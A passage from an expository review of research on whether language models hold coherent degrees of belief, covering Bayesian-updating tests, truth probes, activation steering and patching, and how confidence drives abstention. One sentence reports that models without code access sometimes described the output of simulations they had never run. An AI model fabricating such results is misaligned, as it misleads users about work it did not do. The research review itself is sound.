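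*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's answers in separate chats can be compared because the questions concern the same possible outcomes. If the answers conflict, either the model's beliefs break the rules of probability or the method of asking distorts them. One could object that separate chats are like separate people, who are free to disagree. This objection is stronger when the prompts assign different roles, and Andrews recommends testing coherence only within one role. Andrews and Sarkar did so and still found incoherence.

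### Networks that learned an invented language

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, make the most ambitious case that language models can have coherent degrees of belief. They trained 60 small networks on an invented language whose only sentences state that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. Each network's training texts came from 15 simulated authors, who each had a consistent view of the order but agreed on only part of it. Betz and Richardson took a network's degree of belief in "a comes before b" to be the probability it gave to "before" when they blanked out that word.

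Learning from texts by consistent authors did not make the networks' probabilities coherent. Their probabilities for a sentence and its opposite added up to 1, but they often broke the multiplication rule, and they changed when the same premises appeared in a different order. Betz and Richardson then had each network write texts based on its strongest beliefs and learn from those texts. This self-training greatly reduced both faults.

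Finally, they introduced a fact that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Networks that continued self-training came to assign the new fact a high probability and adjusted their other probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but with enough error that Betz and Richardson call them at most "noisy Bayesian agents". Networks trained only on the new fact ended up with badly incoherent probabilities.

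Some of their measures are stricter than probability theory. One requires the probability of "a before c" to be at least the product of the probabilities of "a before b" and "b before c". Suppose a reader equally trusts three authors, who give the orders abc, bca and cab. She gives "a before b" and "b before c" a probability of 2/3 each, and "a before c" 1/3. Her credences are coherent, but they fail the test because the product, 4/9, is more than 1/3.

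The experiment shows that a network trained only to fill in missing words can acquire fairly coherent probabilities and revise them. But it is a poor guide to how coherent a chatbot's probabilities will be, because real writers contradict themselves and English has many more kinds of sentence than "a comes before b". The networks also took in new evidence through further training, which changed their parameters, whereas a chatbot usually gets its evidence in the prompt.

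### Changing probabilities when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule, which gave the answer in the two-coin example, states how probable a hypothesis $H$ should be after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, the text "My favourite author is" continues with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is an earlier remark, "I prefer reading social observers." The remark should change the odds between the two authors by a factor that depends on how much more likely an Austen reader is to make it than a Shakespeare reader. The researchers calculated both the expected and the actual change from the model's own token probabilities.

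The actual and expected changes in probability were correlated in every model, with correlations ranging from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 tested. But all the models changed their probabilities too little. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 3. Random errors in the expected changes may explain part of this shortfall, because they make the models look less responsive to evidence than they are.

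Another test uses evidence that the model generates itself. Suppose a model is shown eight tosses of a coin, six of them heads, and gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the next toss. It then makes up the result of that toss and gives a probability for the one after. If it started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives 0.727 after an invented head and 0.636 after an invented tail. The average, weighted by how often the model invents each, is 0.7 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.636 = 0.70, the same as before. Under Bayes' rule the probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. If the model instead moved to 0.75 and 0.65, the average would be 0.72, and its probability of heads would have risen on average without any new evidence from the coin.

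In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. After 50 observed coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian.

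That conclusion assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, because otherwise the expected prediction doesn't have to stay constant. The experimenters knew that the order of the tosses didn't matter, but a model that gave some probability to a pattern in them could fail the test without breaking the rules of probability. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) adds that sampled outputs make it hard to tell changes in a model's beliefs from random variation from sampling, and uses the output probabilities directly.

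Models can give much more accurate probabilities when they reason first. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and gave models all the relevant probabilities along with the results of up to six experiments. Models that had to answer at once were far from the correct probabilities, while several that could reason step by step first were almost exactly right. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct answer when it could run code but did poorly when it couldn't. Without code, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run.

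An exercise like this tests whether a model can do a calculation, which a spreadsheet can also do. Filbry and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions is more informative about belief, because the model has to combine its own estimates, such as how likely each animal is to swim. Reasoning helped there as well, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its estimates for up to ten questions.

Training can also improve updating without step-by-step reasoning. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user and learn the user's preferences over five rounds. One copy of Gemma 2 had been trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights users actually preferred. On new cases, the first agreed with the ideal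 assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to chance. Training on the true preferences presumably works less well because the evidence in early rounds isn't enough to infer them.

Probes recovered beliefs about the user's tastes from both trained models, but more accurately from the first. When the researchers transferred those beliefs into the second model's activations, its recommendations moved closer to the ideal, though they did not match the first model's. This is good evidence that training can produce graded beliefs that a model uses, at least for choosing flights.

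### No credence, or a distorted one

Incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has no credences. As Yamin and colleagues point out, someone can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. The people in the election study committed a conjunction fallacy in most of their "and" judgments, but few people would conclude that they had no opinion about Ohio. Models may likewise have credences that their answers distort, or they may have none and produce a new number for each question from its wording and the rest of the prompt.

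The phone battery result fits the second explanation, but irrelevant numbers sway people too. The link between coherence and accuracy fits the first, although better models might just be better at both. If GPT-OSS-120B has credences underneath, the distortion must be mostly systematic, because its answers hardly vary. The Bayesian Sampler describes one such distortion, which makes the parts of an event add up to more than the whole. But in Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the parts added up to less (0.78 against 0.82). They chose that case because it was unusually incoherent, so it doesn't refute the theory, though many similar cases would.

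A better test would use some of a model's answers to estimate its credences and how its answers distort them, then use those estimates to predict other answers in new chats. Suppose the model's credences are 0.7 in rain, 0.2 in rain with wind and 0.5 in rain without wind. With the distortion from the earlier example, it should state 0.66, 0.26 and 0.50, so its answers for the two kinds of rain would add up to 0.10 more than its answer for rain. The same excess should appear whenever someone splits an event in two, however they word the question. If no set of credences with a fixed distortion could predict new answers better than the wording alone does, there would be little reason to think the model had credences. Smolin and Wilder predicted many responses from one hidden number per case, which is encouraging, but a test with only one number per case can't show how credences in different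 events fit together.

Researchers could also change the model's activations directly. If a state inside the model is its credence in rain, strengthening that state should raise the stated probability of rain and lower the stated probability of a dry day by the same amount. It should normally raise the probability of both rain and wind as well, even when each question comes in a separate chat. If the model invents a number for each question, no single state should have all these effects.

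## Is there a confidence signal inside the model, apart from word likelihood?

If a model's answers distort an underlying credence, that credence should be represented in its activations. But a signal in the activations that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones is only weak evidence of such a credence. The model computes its word probabilities from the same activations, and those probabilities also tend to be higher for right answers.

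An internal state would be more interesting as a confidence signal if it tracked whether the answer is true and contained information that the probabilities of the answer's words lack. A state that registered only the length of an answer would differ from word likelihood but would be useless as a guide to truth. A state that copied the probability of "Canberra" when the model is asked for Australia's capital would track truth to some extent but add no information.

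### Reading activations and changing them

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on thousands of statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

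$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations (4,096 numbers per layer in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about another subject.

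A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to an investor whose uncle gives her stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so she reverses every tip and makes excellent forecasts. Her forecasts depend on his tips, but they aren't his beliefs, and he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe's training likewise rewards any use of the activations that gives accurate results, whether or not the model uses them that way.

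To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations. In activation steering, they add a chosen direction $v$ while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ is added to the activations. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations in two sets of cases. If two activations average (3, 1) when a model states high confidence and (1, 2) when it states low confidence, $v$ is (2, −1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, adding $\alpha v$ to activations of (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5). If the model then states higher confidence, the direction $v$ affects its output.

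In activation patching, researchers replace a model's activations at one token and one layer with those from another run, then check whether the output moves towards that other run's output. If it does, the copied activations were enough to cause part of the difference between the two outputs.

### The first truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, using about 6,000 statements on six subjects. Probes trained on five subjects did fairly well on the sixth, which suggested that the model represented truth in a general way. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30B with similar success. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

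| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The probes scored lower, as they would if they rated "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation similarly. The probes in the last column, whose training included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, still did little better than chance.

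Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements and trains a probe to give each pair two probabilities, $p_+$ and $p_-$, that add up to 1 without both being near 0.5. The penalty is

$$(1-p_+-p_-)^2 + \min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

They reported accuracies that were often above 80%, but Levinstein and Herrmann got only 50 to 57% with LLaMA 30B and simple negations. At the last layer, their probe gave an average score of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect negation, which also satisfies the formula.

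Even a successful probe of this kind couldn't measure degrees of belief, because training pushes it towards certainty whatever the model's credence is. If a model had a credence of 0.6 in a statement, a probe that reported 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would have a penalty of 0.16, while one that reported 0.99 and 0.01 would have a penalty of 0.0001.

### Probes on newer models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute earlier probes' failures to the models being probed. They trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the six subjects in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success, so a probe could pass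 and still be of little practical use. On a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random parameters, probes reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so the probes had not created the distinction between true and false statements.

The choice of layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on sentences of the same kind. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. They worked for both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers, so this doesn't explain their result, and the age of their model is the likelier cause.

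Probes trained on simple statements can do much worse on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but in a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists. Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

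*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, truth probes trained on one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the others. The same probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all kinds of cases together did well on all of them, so the activations contained a general truth direction. But steering the model along this direction slightly lowered its preference for correct answers, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised it. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though it carries information about truth.

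Newer probes have overcome the simplest failures, at least in stronger models. But they are still weak evidence for *degrees* of belief, because an output of 0.7 may reflect only uncertainty in the probe's classification of the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested training probes on chances rather than on truth and falsehood. For example, one could tell a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, and train the probe to output 0.4 for "The ball drawn is purple".

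### Computed on request or stored in advance?

The most thorough study of a confidence signal, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), works backwards from the confidence models state to how they compute it. The researchers mainly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. They showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break. They then listed ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", told the model to pick one without reasoning, and ended the prompt with "Confidence:". The model's next token gave its choice.

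One hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only on request, by assessing the question and answer when it reaches the final colon. The other is that the model assesses the answer automatically, stores the result near it and retrieves it on request. Changing the activations at the newline right after the answer can test this. Information flows only forwards, so those activations cannot reflect a request that appears later in the text. If changing them changes the stated confidence in a predictable direction, the model must have stored something relevant before the request.

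The researchers first built a steering direction from the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were right, so the direction separated high from low confidence, not right from wrong answers. Adding it at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mainly at layers 30 to 35, which fits a signal that moves from the newline to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or the one just before the answer.

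The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer assess the answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the newline alone, at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. A complementary test left the answer intact and replaced the newline's activations with an average over confident and unconfident cases, which disrupted some of the confidence reports.

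These results could also arise if the newline stored the answer itself and the model assessed it later. To test this, the researchers swapped the newline's activations between unrelated questions. The model's stated confidence fell when a question it was confident about received activations from one it was unsure about, and rose with the opposite swap. Both shifts exceeded any change from control swaps between questions with similar confidence. The content of the other question's answer cannot explain why the model's stated confidence moved towards the level for that question.

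Finally, they traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens into a token's activations. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked one connection at a time.

| Blocked connection | Replies that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From question and answer to final colon | about 10% | none stood out |
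| From the token after the newline to final colon (control) | about 10% | none stood out |
| From newline to final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
| From answer to newline | about 20% | 22–28 |

The colon does not seem to need direct access to the question or answer. Information passes from the answer's tokens to the newline, and from there to the colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection from the newline to the colon had no effect, probably because the signal could pass through the more than 100 tokens between them. But cutting the newline off from all later tokens changed about 20% of the replies.

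The experiments are strong evidence that the model stores a confidence signal before anyone asks for it. The effects are modest, though, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this route as the main one, not the only one. They found the same pattern when the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the swap worked mainly in one direction. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping the newline's activations worked, but averaging them out made no difference. Probes found confidence information throughout the last part of the written reasoning, so the model could presumably retrieve it from there.

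It is less certain that the model stores the signal *while answering*. In these experiments, Gemma was reading back answers it had written earlier. Kumaran and colleagues point out that reading and writing the same text produce the same activations, but this holds only if everything before the answer is also the same. Here it differed, because the original prompt had opened with the confidence instructions. The experiments therefore show only that the model has assessed an answer by the time it has finished reading it.

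### More than word likelihood

The stored signal might still only record how probable the answer's words were. Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction for people. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the choice. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards, which is how someone can blurt out "Sydney" and immediately realize it is wrong.

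To compare the two accounts, Kumaran and colleagues recorded the log-probability of every token in each answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it). They summarized these in six ways, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Another result also suggests that stated confidence depends on more than word likelihood. The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word from the activations at the token just before the answer, but changing those activations did not affect the stated confidence.

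Stated confidence therefore reflects more than word likelihood, but the 38% figure needs careful interpretation. It comes from comparing six numbers with several thousand activations, which also contain information about the question's subject and the answer's wording. That information could influence stated confidence even if it has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Average log-probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71. Whatever goes into stated confidence besides word likelihood did not make it a better guide to correctness overall, which counts against treating the signal as a superior kind of self-knowledge.

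Ghosh and colleagues reported in October 2026 that stated confidence and internal probes were almost uncorrelated (0.086), which is a further reason for caution. The correlation rose to 0.83 after they calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, but the higher figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the sets. Two signals can agree about which sets are harder and still disagree about which answers within a set are more likely to be correct.

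This result conflicts less with the Gemma experiments than it seems to. Ghosh and colleagues read the activations before the model began its answer, and they trained their probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree, not whether the answer was right. In Gemma, a probe at the token before the answer explained only about a quarter as much of the variation in stated confidence as a probe at the newline did. If a model bases its stated confidence on an assessment of the finished answer, a probe that reads the activations before the answer should match that confidence poorly. The Qwen models were also much smaller, and their stated confidence varied so much with the format that it could hardly have matched any single internal signal.

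Ghosh and colleagues also included a control that many probing studies lack, a simple classifier trained only on the words of the question. On recall questions, their probes became informative on average 7% of the way through the layers, compared with 28% for reasoning problems. But in nine of the eleven recall tests, the probe at that early layer did no better than the word classifier, so it may have detected only that certain kinds of question tend to be hard.

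At their best layers, the probes beat the word classifier in all eleven recall tests, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81. Choosing the best of 21 layers inflates the probes' scores a little, but the probes probably still use some information beyond the question's wording. Kumaran and colleagues' comparison with log-probabilities had no word-classifier control, so part of the 38% may come from differences between questions that look easy and questions that look hard.

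### How small a push changes the answer

In another proposal from October 2026, *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues measure how hard they have to push a model's activations before its answer changes. This doesn't require training a probe on right and wrong answers. They use the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to produce later. Just before the answer begins, they find the word that most often ranks first across the last ten layers. They then steer the model towards or away from that word in steps of 1% of the activations' size, up to 50%. The causal robustness margin is the smallest push that changes the answer's meaning.

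In three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, right answers had larger average margins than wrong ones on all five question sets. The separation was moderate, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.75. The table gives the average margins on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions.

| Model | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, right | TruthfulQA, wrong |
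|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.163 | 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.096 | 0.026 | 0.148 | 0.112 |

The wrong answers on TruthfulQA were about as hard to dislodge as the right answers on TriviaQA. The margin therefore measures how firmly a model produces an answer, even when that answer is a popular misconception.

The margin also overlaps with word likelihood. If "Canberra" is only slightly more probable than "Sydney", a small push should be enough to reverse their order. But the overlap is incomplete. Combining the margin with agreement among sampled answers improved error detection for every model and question set. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.75. Combining the margin with measures based on token probabilities usually helped too, but on medical exam questions it worsened the results for all three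 models.

Komanduri and colleagues also tested whether learning a fact makes a model's answer more robust. They trained models on facts about certain people and things, which raised Llama's accuracy on questions about them from 11% to 55%. For questions Llama had newly learned to answer, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. But in Qwen, the overall margin rose almost as much for things not in the training text (from 0.030 to 0.046) as for those that were (from 0.031 to 0.049), so some of the increase must have come from the training itself rather than the new knowledge.

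### Does the signal track truth?

The best evidence that the stored signal tracks truth comes from a model detecting its own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let the model answer again.

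Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About three quarters of its answers were right, so at these rates roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, especially implausible ones.

Word likelihood does not explain which errors Gemma caught. Among the wrong answers, log-probability predicted Gemma's rejections no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the confidence it had stated earlier reached 0.74 and a probe at the newline reached 0.89. If a right answer and a wrong answer had the same log-probability, Gemma would reject the wrong one about a third of the time and hardly ever reject the right one, so its rejection is evidence about truth that the log-probability does not contain.

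Gemma's second answers support this, raising its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused the improvement. Some of what it had learned must have favoured the right answer without determining its first answer, much as a person may fail to recall a name but recognize that the one she just said is wrong. The activations at the newline weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (an AUROC of 0.61), while stated confidence and log-probability did not predict this at all.

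Patching again showed that the signal affects the output. After the researchers scrambled the answer's tokens, restoring the newline's activations at layer 30 recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Averaging out the newline's activations alone did not reduce this ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal. Probes could also predict Gemma's verdict from some later tokens where patching had no effect, which again shows that a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use at that position.

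Gemma 3 27B therefore appears to have an internal state that contains information beyond word likelihood and tracks whether its answers are correct. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same main results. Across all answers, however, log-probability was slightly better than stated confidence at separating right from wrong (0.76 against 0.74). The signal adds the most information about errors that the model catches, but it can't replace word likelihood in general.

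This state is also narrower than a credence about the world. The model computes it once an answer is present, and it concerns whether that answer fits the question. A person can be 70% sure of rain before anyone has mentioned the weather. The true answer to a trivia question is also nearly always the usual one, so it is hard to determine from these tests whether the state tracks true answers or usual ones.

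## Does the model act on its confidence?

A state inside a model can predict which answers are right without being a belief. A woman's aching knee may predict rain as well as her opinion does, but she picks up an umbrella because of her opinion. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, a state that never affects what a model does is at best correlated with the truth. The simplest way to apply this standard is to let a model decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, and see whether it declines when its confidence is low.

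### An option to decline

Kumaran and colleagues tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, each with four answer options. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate".

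In the first phase, the models had to pick one of four options, and the probability of the chosen option served as their confidence. The researchers measured this before mentioning abstention, so it could not reflect a decision to abstain. GPT-4o, their main model, got 63.7% of the questions right. Its raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers rescaled them with a temperature of 4.1. With two options, that would turn a probability of 99% into 75%.

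The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt included a warning that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline to answer. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve relating confidence to the probability of abstaining. A 10-point increase in confidence went with a drop of about 12 points in the probability of abstaining. They estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. That figure depends on what else the regression includes, since their published coefficients for a regression on confidence alone give 56%.

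The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o was simply declining questions that look hard. They measured how often it got each question right over 20 runs with the options reordered, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and the question's topic. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these, but it still left most of the behaviour unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.11, and all the measures together scored 0.14, on a scale of fit where 0 is no better than guessing the average rate and 1 is perfect.

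The other models also abstained more when their confidence was low, but they differed greatly in how readily they did so.

| Model | Right, with no option to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Confidence at which it abstained half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
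| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |

The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore apply to models that abstain more often.

Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it gave up about 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. This means its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, but the model can still be acting on it.

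The researchers applied the same temperature to every question, so the heavy rescaling added no information about any particular question, even though they chose the temperature using the right answers to a separate set. Rescaled confidence predicted abstention better than raw confidence, probably because the raw values crowd together near 100%.

### Raising and lowering confidence

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so in the third phase the researchers steered Gemma's activations. They built the steering direction from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the probability of Gemma's best option was much higher than that of abstaining, and on the other 25 the margin was small. Because all 50 answers were correct, the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

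The researchers then steered Gemma on 500 new questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. As Gemma abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers tried to separate two explanations for the effect of steering. Steering might have shifted probability from abstaining to the answers, or it might have changed the decision rule, so that Gemma abstained more or less often at the same confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to the shift in probability and 26% to the changed rule, and conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

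That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the margin is the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining. Suppose Gemma gives its best option a probability of 0.4 on two questions, but gives abstaining 0.1 on one and 0.3 on the other. The margins are then 0.3 and 0.1, even though Gemma is equally confident in both answers. A direction that separates such questions might represent only an inclination to abstain. Both probabilities differed between the groups the researchers used. The best option averaged 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, while abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27.

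Kumaran and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a steering direction should come from the setting where it is used, and that confidence feeds into a decision to abstain only in this setting. This is a sensible way to get a direction that works, but it doesn't separate confidence from a tendency to abstain.

The division into 67% and 26% doesn't separate them either. Gemma always gave the most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than any answer. The researchers' finding that most of the effect on abstention went through a change in the margin is therefore partly true by definition.

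A cleaner direction would come from a setting in which nobody has mentioned abstaining. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) built two such directions in the newer Gemma 4 31B, one from low to high stated confidence and the other from low to high token probability, and removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering along either direction changed how often the model later abstained. Steering towards low stated confidence clearly raised abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. The test covered one model and 200 questions, but it is better evidence that confidence itself affects the decision to abstain.

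### Following a stated threshold

A person who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain may take an umbrella to a wedding but not to the corner shop. Her credence is the same in both cases, but getting wet would be worse at the wedding. If a model's tendency to abstain had nothing to do with probability, we would not expect it to vary with the stakes in this way.

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to judge silently how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if that probability was above a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. A regression of abstention on the threshold alone had a fit of 0.11. Adding first-phase confidence raised the fit to 0.24, and the two predictors had about equal influence.

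GPT-4o did not follow the instruction exactly. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold $T$ and its confidence $C$, both in per cent, satisfied

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained at a threshold of 60% when it should have answered. The researchers suggest that it treated a mistake as worse than an unnecessary abstention. The other models had different biases.

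| | Rise in threshold that offsets one more point of confidence | Threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstained half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction exactly | 1.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |

Gemma at first hardly responded to the instruction, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way more or less guaranteed that the threshold would have an effect, but not that confidence would. Confidence had a real but small effect in Gemma, with the fit rising from 0.34 to 0.37.

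For GPT-4o, this phase is stronger evidence than the steering. At the same level of confidence, the model made different decisions as the threshold changed, which is how a credence should work.

### Confidence or readiness to commit?

The models had also stated their confidence in words, choosing from ten classes after seeing their first answers. This stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet in all four models it helped predict abstention even when the regression already included token probability, and it is unclear why.

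Kumaran studied this in eight models, four of which reasoned step by step. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, and later decided whether to commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability did not reliably predict either one better than the other.

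This gap is not surprising in itself. If a forecaster takes an umbrella whenever she gives rain at least a 50% chance, her forecasts perfectly predict whether she takes it, but they can still be wrong about the rain. Kumaran made the same point more formally, and therefore removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probability. In the models that did not reason step by step, what remained still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but did not predict whether the answer was right (0.49).

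The activations showed a similar split. Immediately after Gemma 4's answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes used almost unrelated directions. The abstention probe reached 0.68 at the end of the question, so most of the signal appeared once the model had an answer to assess. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

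This signal looks more like a yes or no than a degree of belief, which could take any value from 0 to 1. Along the direction that predicted whether the model would abstain, its activations fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained.

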